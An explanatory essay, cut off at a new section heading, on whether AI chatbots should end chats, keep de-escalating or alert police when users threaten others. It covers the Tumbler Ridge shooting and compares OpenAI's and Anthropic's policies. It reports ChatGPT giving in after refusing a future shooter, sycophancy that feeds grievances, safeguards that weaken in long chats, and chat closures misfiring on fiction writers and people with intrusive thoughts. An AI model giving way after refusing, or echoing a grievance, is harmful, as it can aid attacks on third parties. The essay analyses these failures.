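# Ending contact or de-escalating when a user threatens to harm someone else

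## Violent statements to chatbots and the possible responses

People sometimes tell an AI chatbot that they want to hurt another person. Most are probably angry and will soon forget the remark, but a few mean it. The chatbot has to reply either way, usually within seconds and before any person has read the message. The company behind it can respond in three broad ways. It can end contact by closing the chat or by pausing or banning the account (disengagement). It can have the chatbot continue the conversation, refuse any help with an attack, and try to calm the person and gain time (de-escalation). Or it can report the user to the police or another outside body (referral). Companies can combine these responses, and staff within the same company sometimes disagree about when to use each one.

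The question reached a wide public in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a young resident of the town. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister. About a dozen employees took part in the debate, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Standard. Some of them took the messages as a sign of real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided against alerting the police because the company had found no planning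 that it considered credible and imminent.

Van Rootselaar also had a second account. OpenAI has a system meant to catch banned users who return, but O'Leary conceded that the company found this account only after the shooter's name had become public. Most of what outsiders know about the chats comes from Mark Follman of the magazine *Mother Jones*, who reviewed large parts of them. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman found long fantasies of mass killing and exchanges that continued until the day of the attack. ChatGPT refused some requests but did not always keep refusing. OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

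On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educator before killing herself.

OpenAI has since changed its position. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that under revised criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, asked OpenAI to go further by reviewing every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsidering whether the police should see it, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not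 alert law enforcement." Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) includes his full letter. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

By then the family of a badly injured girl had sued OpenAI for negligence. In July the provincial government announced that it was also pursuing legal action, as Weichel (2026) reported in *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*. New details of the chats were still coming out in November; the province's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, responded to them in The Canadian Press' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). Geist (2026), however, argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for more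 openness from AI companies instead of more referrals to police.

Nobody can tell from this case what a different response from OpenAI, such as calling the police, would have achieved. Eby said that the company could have prevented the shooting, and he may be right. But the police already knew Van Rootselaar. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), the authorities had had contact with her several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A tip from OpenAI might have changed their view of her, or it might have made no difference.

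The case is also a poor test of the alternatives. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, so it does not show what an effective ban would have done. She kept talking to a chatbot until the last day, but it sometimes gave in, so the case does not show the effect of a system that steadily refuses and tries to calm the user. There is also a selection problem. The public learned of this ban because a massacre followed it. Users who hurt nobody after OpenAI banned them do not make the news, and without them we cannot estimate how often violence follows a ban.

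### From a refusal to a call to the police

A company can take several steps between ignoring a violent message and calling the police. These steps differ in what the user can still do and how much the company can still see afterwards.

| Step | What the user can still do | What the company can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one request | Rephrase it, ask for something else, keep talking | The rest of the chat, including what the user tries next |
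| Redirect: refuse, then steer toward calming down, another option or a helpline | Take up the suggestion, ignore it or leave | The user's reply, though not whether they called anyone |
| End the chat | Start a new chat on the same account | The closed chat and any new one, but not what the user would have said next |
| Pause the account | Wait, open another account, go to another service | Old chats only, until the pause ends |
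| Ban the account | Appeal, open another account, go to another service | Old chats and the appeal |
| Send the chat to human review | Carry on as before, if the account stays open | The same chats, with a person now weighing the context |
| Refer the user to the police | Depends on what the police do and on whether the company also closes the account | New chats if the account stays open; perhaps nothing of what the police do |

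OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The models may still discuss violence for factual, historical or preventive purposes, but without operational detail. A chatbot can also go a little further than refusing and redirect the user, for example by asking what happened, suggesting they put off a decision until tomorrow, or giving the number of a local helpline.

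On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced two steps that fall between a refusal and a ban. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will be able to close a chat if the user seems fixated on violence or on doing someone serious harm, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several closures. Threat assessors, who judge whether a person poses a danger, use "fixation" for a growing preoccupation with a person, grievance or cause, and treat it as a warning sign. OpenAI also announced tighter limits on weapons information for teenagers, but chat closures and account pauses apply to users of every age, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Ending a chat is a weak barrier by itself because users can start another, which OpenAI anticipates by allowing for a pause after several closures.

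A ban is supposed to be firmer. OpenAI can disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. After a ban, the company can't see what the person does next unless it recognizes them when they return. Research on other platforms has looked at how often people return. The company may still have what the person wrote before the ban. Solomon's request for a second look at a year of flagged messages implies that OpenAI had kept them.

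Classifiers, blocklists and other software tools flag accounts for human review. Trained staff then read the exchange in context, along with any pattern of behavior over time. They can dismiss the case, enforce the rules or pass it on for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Only a small share of cases gets that far, and staff refer some of those to the police. Between July and September 2026, according to Constantin, staff sent law enforcement more than 200 such referrals. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. A chatbot can refuse or close a chat at once, but a person may not look at the case until the next day or later.

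The order of the steps is also less fixed than a ladder suggests. Refusing, redirecting, ending, pausing and banning all change what the user can do on the service, while review and referral change who knows what the user said. A company can therefore call the police and leave the account open, or ban the user and tell nobody outside, as OpenAI did in June 2025. A ban doesn't put anyone in a position to check on the user or warn a possible victim, though much of the argument about OpenAI's decision treats a ban as a lesser form of police report.

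### What the person might mean

The right step depends on what lies behind the words. A chatbot that hears about violence may be dealing with any of the following (the examples are invented):

- Venting: "My boss humiliated me again today and I could strangle him."
- Fiction: "Write the scene where my heroine finally kills the man who betrayed her."
- Intrusive thoughts that the person fears: "I keep picturing myself hurting my baby and it makes me sick."
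- A conditional threat: "If she takes the kids away from me on Friday, I'll kill her."
- A stated plan: "I've decided to hurt my manager, and I'm doing it on Thursday after work."

Only the conditional threat and the plan clearly express violent intent, meaning a stated wish, plan or decision to physically harm another person. Someone who is venting uses violent language to show how angry they are. Simply asking what happened is often enough to tell venting from violent intent, and it takes very little effort.

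The content of a violent passage matters more than whether it is labeled fiction. A scene can be as brutal as the writer likes without giving instructions a reader could follow, but a passage that would work as instructions is still unsafe in a novel.

People with intrusive violent thoughts are the easiest to treat unfairly. The thoughts are unwanted and horrify the person who has them. They are a well-known symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and many new parents have them. A crude filter that checks for a victim and a violent act will flag a mother who confesses such a thought. If the chat then closes or the police come to her door, she may well conclude that she is as dangerous as she feared.

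A conditional threat is more serious, but it also reveals what the violence depends on. The condition suggests that the speaker has not fully decided, and the event they named may be open to change. For example, a lawyer can contest a custody decision. The condition may also indicate when the danger will arise, which matters to anyone deciding how quickly to act.

A stated plan is no longer conditional. Detail makes it more alarming, but a lack of detail does little to reassure. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT.

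People also move between these categories. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can seem harmless on its own even though the pattern across a long conversation, or several conversations, is more worrying. An employee who vents about a manager on Monday may have a plan to attack the manager by Thursday. A system that evaluates each message separately will miss the change, and so will a company that closed the account in between.

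### Why the response to suicide risk does not simply carry over

AI companies already have a routine for users who talk about killing themselves, and it would be convenient to extend it to users who talk about killing someone else. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to avoid facilitating harm, de-escalate, show local crisis resources and encourage the person to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT directs them to emergency help. In April 2026, OpenAI was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. The document that describes these measures sets out a much stricter policy on violence toward others, with zero tolerance, bans and, in some cases, a call to the police.

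Some of that difference is justified, because there is a third party. A suicidal person is both the source of the danger and the one in danger, so helping them also protects the potential victim. When a user threatens a former partner, these are different people, and what helps the user may not protect the former partner. The former partner has not consented to the risk that a long, patient conversation will fail, and probably does not know it is taking place. The user's wishes and comfort therefore cannot be the only considerations. This does not settle the matter in favor of ending contact, because closing the chat also risks the former partner's life if talking would have worked.

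The user may also be hostile to help. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is often looking for relief, but a person with a grievance may want the chatbot as an ally or a tool. They may take the suggestion of a counselor as an insult because they see the other person as the problem. A helpline number at the end of a refusal is unlikely to help them much.

The considerations around confidentiality also differ when a user threatens someone else. A company that breaks a suicidal user's confidence does so for that user's benefit, but a company that reports a threat against someone else is acting for the other person, and the user may face a police visit or an arrest. An innocent person's safety is a stronger reason to report. But the user then has a stronger reason to say nothing next time, and a mistaken report can seriously harm someone who would never have hurt anyone.

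Whom to alert also depends on whether the user is threatening suicide or violence. A parent is the obvious person to alert about a suicidal teenager, and OpenAI has extended its parental notifications to violence. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* says that parents will be told if OpenAI deactivates a linked teen account over violent threats. Telling parents will often be sensible, but relatives can be targets, and Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and brother.

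The same person can also be at risk of both suicide and violence to others. Follman found images of both self-harm and violence to others in the Tumbler Ridge accounts, and the shooter died by suicide. Software that classifies users as either suicidal or violent, and follows a different script for each, will miss one of the risks in such people.

### Where everyone agrees

Nobody in this debate thinks a chatbot should give operational help, meaning information or action that would make an attack easier, whether the company then bans the user, keeps talking or calls the police. OpenAI has tightened its limits further since the shooting. In October it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks to users of any age, whatever their reason for asking.

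Chatbots do not always follow the agreed principle. ChatGPT sometimes refused Van Rootselaar at first and then answered. A soothing tone does very little good if the chatbot goes on to answer the question, so any case for staying in the conversation depends on the chatbot continuing to refuse throughout.

The dispute is over what a chatbot should do besides refuse, and OpenAI has committed to two different responses. In February 2026 O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's models should emphasize de-escalation when users are in distress or pursuing prohibited behavior. Eight months later the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats by itself. A chatbot can do both by refusing and trying to calm the user first, then closing the chat if the conversation reaches a certain point. But OpenAI still has to decide what that point is, and who else should be told about the threat after the chat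 ends.

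## The case for ending contact

One argument for ending contact is that a company can control whether its product takes part in what an angry user does next, even though it can't control the user. This argument doesn't depend on believing that closing a chat makes anyone less violent. The company also has little reason to trust a chatbot with a conversation that would make a trained professional nervous. On this view, a company that doesn't know whether talking helps should end the conversation. OpenAI moved some way toward that position in October 2026.

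### What OpenAI announced in October 2026

OpenAI announced the automatic chat closures and temporary account pauses in its post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the fullest account of the post's wording. Before it closes a chat, ChatGPT will also withhold more of the information that someone could misuse if the user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence.

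OpenAI did not define those warning signs, and it said it was still working on how to recognize them reliably and when to intervene. It has promised a public safety report in early 2027, but Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI has not committed to publishing how many accounts it bans or how many chats ChatGPT ends.

The rollout has probably begun. OpenAI said in October that the rollout would start within a few weeks. By mid-November, its help page on account warnings, suspensions and closures directed users to an article on why ChatGPT had ended their conversation or suspended their account over concerns about violence. This isn't proof, because OpenAI may have published the article shortly before the launch.

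OpenAI's policy on banning users is older and stricter than its policy on ending chats. In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others and could ban those users. In April 2026, it wrote that it aims to cut off access immediately once it finds a bannable offense. Staff review a case before a ban, whereas ChatGPT can end a chat without a person involved.

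### A chatbot may feed the grievance

A person with a grievance tells the chatbot one side of a story, and the chatbot can't ask the other people involved, such as a former wife or a manager, what happened. If it tends to agree with its users (which researchers call sycophancy), it will usually accept the person's account, and each sympathetic reply will reinforce the grievance a little. After an hour, someone who started out furious with a colleague may feel that an impartial listener has found the colleague at fault.

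Trying to calm the user can make the situation worse, because a good listener usually starts by acknowledging how the other person feels. "It makes sense that you're angry" is reasonable to say to an employee whose boss has humiliated him, but if he is deciding whether to hurt the boss, he may hear it as permission to do so.

OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that something similar can happen. It describes a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful, ask curious questions and "subtly reinforce" the belief. The company was working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger and recommend rest, and it reported that its new model, GPT-5, was already less sycophantic. But a grievance is harder to handle than a false belief about sleep, because the employee may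 be quite right about his boss and wrong only about what to do, whereas the driver has made a factual mistake that the chatbot can correct.

This argument holds only if chatbots endorse the grievances of people who talk about violence and that endorsement makes those people more likely to act. Researchers can test the first claim with chat logs. The second is much harder to establish, because people who already lean toward violence may also be the ones who press a chatbot until it agrees. The argument also depends on where the user would go instead, which might be to a sensible friend or to a forum where others encourage them.

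### Long chats leave room for rehearsal and planning

Even a chatbot that never agrees with the user gives them a place to rehearse. A person can go over the same imagined confrontation night after night and settle details they had left vague. The chatbot's questions may help them do it. Asking "When will you see him next?" helps judge how urgent the danger is, but it also invites the user to think about when to act.

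A chatbot may respond less safely as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. ChatGPT's inconsistent refusals in the Tumbler Ridge chats look similar, though the length of the chats may not have caused them.

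OpenAI has since worked on the problem. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports internal tests on simulated high-risk conversations. In long single chats, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases but by only 16% in cases of harm to others. When the danger became clear only across several chats, safe responses in cases of harm to others improved by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so we can't tell how often the model still fails. If the 16% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 50% to 58%, or from 80% to 93%.

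OpenAI uses safety summaries, short factual notes that it keeps for a limited time, to carry warning signs from one chat to the next. These notes strengthen the case for closing a chat, because ChatGPT can still take the earlier threat into account if the user comes back. The user also starts a new, short exchange, where the safeguards work best. Without the notes, the user could return to a chatbot with no record of the threat.

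This argument holds only if long conversations bring people closer to an attack more often than they calm them down. If most people talk themselves out of attacking, closing the chat early does harm. Even if the argument is right, it supports limiting how long such a chat can run more than it supports closing the chat at the first threat.

### A ban takes away a tool

Refusals stop only the requests that a chatbot recognizes as dangerous. Someone planning an attack may also ask questions that would look innocent coming from anyone else, and the chatbot has to connect each one to what the user said earlier. If the company bans the user, it no longer has to catch every such question. This matters more with AI agents, which could search, buy things and send messages for an attacker.

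A ban achieves this only if the user can't easily regain access to a chatbot. Van Rootselaar had a second account. Other people may switch to a rival chatbot or run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, where no company can cut them off. The ban may still delay them, which could matter if they are in a rage that would pass within a few days.

For a ban to help, ChatGPT must also have been useful for the attack. Someone who wants to hit his brother doesn't need a chatbot's help, so the argument is strongest for attacks that take preparation. Even for these attacks, a ban adds protection only against what gets past ChatGPT's existing limits, since OpenAI promised in October that ChatGPT would withhold risky information from users whose chats show warning signs.

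### A firm stop shows that the user crossed a line

OpenAI wrote in April that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, happens between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line." If a man talks about beating his brother and a friend gets up and leaves, that shows him more clearly than a frown would that he has gone too far. A chatbot that refuses and then cheerfully offers help with something else can make a threat feel like any other declined request. Closing the chat sets the threat apart, and because access is paused only after several closures, the user has a chance to change course first.

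OpenAI presents no evidence that users take the message this way. They would have to understand why the chat ended and care what the company thinks of them. Someone who already feels wronged by everyone may see the closure as another insult, and someone else may mistake it for a glitch. A clear explanation would prevent that mistake, but it probably wouldn't make the first person feel less insulted.

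The company could also misread its own records. The users most likely to heed a warning are probably those who were never going to attack anyone. If most users behave well after a closure, the warning will look effective even if it has no effect on the few who are dangerous.

### Nobody is supervising the conversation

No human is involved when ChatGPT replies to a threatening user. OpenAI's reviewers, who are already overstretched according to the Pulitzer Center, can read the exchange only afterwards, when it is too late to take back a bad reply. If one threatening conversation in 200 went badly wrong (an invented figure), 10,000 conversations would produce 50 failures, and nobody at the company would know which ones until somebody had read them.

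It is also hard to tell whether a conversation has worked, whereas a company can easily check that its software closed a chat. A user who writes "you're right, I'll leave it" may have calmed down or may just have become more careful. OpenAI's tests measure whether the model gave the intended reply in a simulated dangerous conversation, so they can't show what a real person would have done afterwards.

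This is perhaps the most persuasive of the arguments, since it doesn't require anyone to show that chatbots make people violent. It depends on these conversations going wrong often and badly enough to outweigh the good they do, and on the company having no practical way to bring in a person in time. Better staffing would weaken it, as would good evidence that chatbots can calm people.

But the same doubt applies to closing chats. OpenAI announced the feature before rolling it out, so at that point it can't have had much evidence of how threatening users would react. A cautious company should choose the response likely to do less harm, and it can't assume that closing the chat is that response.

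### Ending a chat does not end the intent

The main objection to ending contact is that the user is still angry after the chat closes, may still have the same plan, and has one fewer voice arguing against it. Marteklas (2026) asks in her Polish headline, *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?*, whether OpenAI cares about safety or is simply washing its hands.

Defenders of ending contact can reply that a company is responsible first for what its own product contributes. Suppose a customer in a bar announces that he is going to beat up his neighbor. The bartender should stop serving him. Nobody will blame the bartender for failing to make the man peaceful, but they might well blame him for serving another drink. OpenAI likewise controls what ChatGPT writes and has very little control over the rest of a user's life. Its October post, in a passage that Rijo quotes, similarly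 describes the company's role as "distinct" from those of police, families and mental-health professionals, who bring "critical authority, context and real-world reach."

The reply is convincing about the company's first duty, but it doesn't show that the company has no others. A bartender who stops serving the man and then watches him walk toward the neighbor's house should probably call someone. Families and police can't step in if they don't know about the threat, and closing a chat doesn't by itself tell them. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would alert the parents of banned teenagers. Those alerts are a start, but at the end of October OpenAI was still working on similar ones for pauses.

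The bar example also leaves out the possibility that matters most to the other side, which is that another ten minutes of conversation, unlike another drink, might help the man calm down. If it would, the company's decision to cut him off is part of its product's contribution to what he does next.

### Ending a chat, pausing an account and banning a user

These measures cost the user very different amounts, so a reason that is good enough for one may be too weak for another.

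Ending a single chat needs the least justification because the user can start another, so software can reasonably act on a suspicion. It is enough that the chat has stopped doing any good, for instance when the user keeps returning to the same fantasy despite several attempts to redirect them. Mistakes still matter, because software could mistake other kinds of repetition for fixation. A novelist may write about a murder for weeks, and a mother may keep returning to her intrusive thoughts because they frighten her.

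A pause also stops the user from using ChatGPT for coursework, job applications and everything else. To justify that, a company needs a pattern across several chats and some reason to think the pause itself will help, such as evidence that the anger usually fades within days. OpenAI requires multiple closures before a pause, which is meant to establish the pattern. But if the software misreads the same novel as a threat each time, three closures are no better evidence than one. The user can appeal through a link in the suspension email.

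A ban is meant to be permanent and amounts to a judgment about what the person did. The company should be able to say which rule the user broke, and someone should have read the exchange in context. OpenAI tells users that it may permanently close an account for facilitating violence, but not merely for discussing a sensitive topic.

The appeal also has to give the user a real chance to explain. In *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, seeyoshirun complained of losing an account over an adult creative-writing project and receiving a rejection 16 minutes after OpenAI confirmed the appeal. This is one user's story and didn't involve threats. But a rejection that fast leaves little time for anyone to consider an explanation, which matters even more for a user wrongly judged to be violent.

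A ban is most justified when the company has good evidence that the user intends to hurt somebody, but the company will then find it hard to explain why it closed the account without telling anyone.

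## The case for staying in the conversation

People who favor staying in the conversation argue that a chatbot may still be able to influence a user who has threatened someone, as long as the user keeps typing. In the strongest version of their position, the chatbot refuses all operational help throughout, and it doesn't take the user's side or promise secrecy. It tries to get the user through the next few hours without violence while the company's staff read the chat and decide whether to call someone.

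Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has adopted part of this position.

### Anthropic's rule and its exception

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in its consumer apps. Claude may end a chat when the user asks it to. It may also do so in extreme cases, when a user is persistently abusive or keeps making harmful requests, but only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope left of a productive exchange. Anthropic directs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

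Anthropic built the feature mainly for Claude's sake. The company doesn't know whether Claude has interests that matter morally, and it wanted an easy precaution in case Claude does. In tests before its release, Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, such as helping with large-scale violence. It also showed what Anthropic called "a pattern of apparent distress" with real users who wanted harmful content, and in simulations it tended to end such chats when it could.

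Anthropic wanted Claude to be able to leave abusive conversations but made an exception for when someone might be about to get hurt, presumably because it thought leaving could make things worse. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that it continues to prioritize users' wellbeing, which doesn't explain why the exception also covers people whom a user threatens. It offers no evidence that a user is less likely to attack someone if Claude stays, so the exception is only weak evidence that staying helps.

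### What Anthropic has published since

Anthropic's later documents don't make clear whether the exception still applies. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith list the feature among the steps the company has taken partly for Claude's wellbeing, but they don't repeat the exception there. They also discuss a user who asks for help making a knife to kill their sister. Claude should refuse but may address the stated intent, and it can stay wary for the rest of the chat even if the user says they were joking. Under the constitution, Claude should also refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information whenever a life is at risk.

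Anthropic also publishes much of Claude's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each chat. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for two recent models. Under the Fable 5 prompt, Claude could end a chat after a single warning if the user mistreated it. The Fable 5.1 prompt no longer mentions ending chats. When Willison asked the model about this, it described unpublished instructions to redirect the user several times and then give a warning before ending the chat. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, and the answer Willison quotes doesn't mention imminent risk. The evidence that the exception is still in force is therefore mostly the 2025 announcement, in which Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment.

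Two other instructions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) fit awkwardly with a long, patient conversation. Claude should give shorter replies when a chat feels risky, and it shouldn't ask users to stay once they are ready to leave. Both are reasonable in most chats. But the case for asking a user to stay is strongest when he has threatened someone and writes, "I'm done talking, I'm going over there."

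### What a company may lose by closing the chat

A person who admits to a violent plan may not admit it again if the chatbot ends the conversation. They may have told a chatbot because it felt safer than telling a spouse or a doctor, and they may conclude that admitting it gets them shut out. This argument assumes that they have told nobody else and that the closure would discourage them from trying again. Some people announce their threats to anyone who will listen, and ending the chat matters much less for them.

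Staying in contact may also delay an attack. If a man is threatening his neighbor in a chat at midnight, an hour later he may be too tired to go to the neighbor's house, or sober enough to decide against it. This works only if the impulse is short-lived and talking keeps him from acting on it. Talking may not stop him, because he can keep chatting on his phone on the way there. If he has planned the attack for months, an extra hour helps only if someone else uses it to intervene.

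The user may reveal more during that hour, including the target, the means and the timing. OpenAI can refer a user to the police without all of these details, but the police can do more if they know the target and the date. Rijo describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and is barred from approaching his son. If the accusation is true, the later chats may have contained a warning that OpenAI would have missed by cutting him off on the first evening. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is fair, because investigators need both sides of the conversation to tell whether a user volunteered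 a detail or the chatbot prompted it.

To get this information, the chatbot has to ask for it, and somebody has to read the answers in time. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Prompts* told Claude Opus 4.7 to avoid safety assessment questions if it suspected that a user was in a mental health crisis. Claude could express concern directly and offer resources instead. Many people who threaten violence are not in such a crisis, but a chatbot may find it hard to tell. The wellbeing instructions for Fable 5.1 no longer include the line about avoiding these questions.

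Closing the chat may also confirm a user's belief that nobody listens to him. But the chatbot will refuse to help him whether or not it ends the chat, so this argument works only if a closure feels worse than a refusal. It probably does for someone who treats the chatbot as a companion, since he can keep talking to it after a refusal. Someone who sees it as a search engine may only be annoyed.

Finally, a user whose chat is ended may move to a less careful system. Staying in the conversation does more to prevent this when the user mainly wants a listener than when they want operational help. Someone who wants operational help has good reason to leave a chatbot that keeps refusing, even if it never closes the chat. Someone who mainly wants a listener might stay for weeks, but if the chatbot shuts them out, they may find one that agrees with everything they say. This argument assumes that the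 first chatbot is the more careful one.

Whether Claude should stay in the conversation depends on how staying affects everyone who sends such a message. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its way of replying works like a policy. Suppose the message is "I'm going to kill my brother" and ten of the 1,000 mean it (all the figures here are invented). Staying is better for most of the other 990, who get a chance to explain themselves. It also saves lives if talking stops four of the ten from attacking and pushes one into an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If those numbers are reversed, staying leads to more deaths, and the convenience of the 990 can't make up for that. The arguments for staying give reasons to expect that it would save lives, but they don't establish it.

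### Objections to staying

A patient user may manipulate the chatbot, for example by saying that he has calmed down and then asking where his brother will be tomorrow. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. In longer exchanges it did about as well as its predecessor. These tests show that a company can't assume its model will refuse consistently, though they don't show how the model would handle a drunk and furious user.

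Defenders of staying can reply that closing a chat doesn't get rid of a manipulative user. When Claude ends a chat, the user can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message to remove the threat and continue from there. If the original chat continues, Claude can still see the threat. This reply is weaker against a ban, and for ChatGPT, whose safety summaries can carry a warning into the next chat. OpenAI rated those summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they are usually right but can contain mistakes.

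The chatbot may also make the man feel better each night without changing his plan. A night without violence is still worth having, because it gives him and everyone else another day to do something about the plan. But a company shouldn't treat his relief as success. Anthropic's instructions for Fable 5.1 partly address this by telling Claude not to reflect a user's feelings back in a way that amplifies negative emotions. The constitution also rules out deception and manipulation, so Claude has to give the man real reasons to wait and can't calm him by inventing an apology from his brother.

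The most serious objection to staying is that it may delay a report the company should make. If the conversation seems to be going well, staff may put off calling the police while the brother doesn't know about the threat. A company can leave the chat open and still make the call, but only if somebody reads the chat in time. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic tells Claude to stay but doesn't mention alerting anyone. Referring the man to emergency services isn't the same, because he would have to call the police on himself.

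When a user has suicidal thoughts, Anthropic wants Claude to respond with compassion and point them to a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. If a man threatens his brother and Claude responds the same way, the brother still isn't warned. That is a decisive objection to continuing the conversation without alerting anyone else, but it isn't a reason for a company to close the chat, because closing it wouldn't warn the brother either.

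### Imminent risk and fixation

OpenAI and Anthropic both let their chatbots end chats, but for different reasons and at different points. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI presents closing chats as part of an effort to intervene earlier, which it is developing with experts in mental health and violence prevention. Anthropic treats ending a chat as a last resort.

| | Anthropic (August 2025) | OpenAI (October 2026) |
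|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Protect the model's possible welfare | Intervene earlier to prevent violence |
| Reason to end a chat | Persistent abuse or harmful requests, after several failed attempts to redirect the user | Signs that the user is fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone |
| User may be about to hurt someone | Claude should not end the chat | Press accounts mention no exception |
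| After the chat ends | The user can start a new chat at once | OpenAI may pause the account after several closures |

Fixation usually shows over weeks, whereas imminent risk is about how soon someone might act. A woman can brood about a former colleague for a year without being about to hurt him, and a man with no history of such thoughts can set out in a rage to hurt someone.

The woman's chats could end under OpenAI's rule. Under Anthropic's, Claude would have much less reason to end them if she was polite and asked for nothing harmful. Anthropic's exception clearly applies to the man, but OpenAI's rule might not apply to him unless the software misclassified a burst of angry messages as fixation. The rules conflict most sharply over someone who is both fixated and about to act, because ChatGPT may end that person's chat and Claude should not.

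OpenAI could remove much of the conflict by adding its own exception. It has said only that ChatGPT will be able to end these chats, and it already trains ChatGPT to de-escalate when a user may harm someone. ChatGPT could check for imminent danger first and close a chat over fixation only if it found none. But it is hard to decide how much evidence of danger the exception should require. Anthropic's exception covers users who "might be" at imminent risk, and a chatbot can rarely rule that out when someone makes a sincere threat. Under that standard, ChatGPT would close very few of the chats that OpenAI is worried about, but if OpenAI required stronger evidence, ChatGPT would sometimes cut off a person who was about to act.

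### One case under both rules

In an invented case, Pavel, a carpenter, believes his brother-in-law cheated him out of the family workshop. He tells a chatbot that he could break the man's neck. This is probably venting, and neither rule gives the chatbot a reason to end the chat.

Over the next three weeks Pavel comes back almost every night. He describes beating his brother-in-law in more and more detail, but he is always polite and never asks for help with it. ChatGPT could end several of these chats, and OpenAI could then pause his account. Claude would probably keep replying, because Pavel is neither abusive nor making harmful requests. If the nightly conversations are making him angrier, OpenAI's rule works better at this stage.

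Pavel is drunk on Friday night and writes that he is going to the workshop now, where his brother-in-law is alone. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude stays in the conversation, refuses anything that would help him and tries to keep him at home. The exception still applies if he starts insulting Claude, so Claude stays. ChatGPT might end the chat at this point. If talking could keep Pavel at home until he is sober, Anthropic's rule works better.

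An exception for imminent danger might not help Pavel on ChatGPT, though. If OpenAI paused his account on Tuesday, he can't send the Friday message from it, so ChatGPT can't recognize that the danger has become imminent. OpenAI would need to give paused users a way to get through in an emergency, or to have acted on what he wrote before the pause.

Pavel's brother-in-law is still at the workshop and doesn't know about any of this. Claude might talk Pavel out of going, but if it fails, the 2025 rule doesn't provide for anyone to warn the brother-in-law. OpenAI could refer Pavel to the police based on the earlier chats, if its staff had read them by Friday.

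## The case for handing over to people who can act

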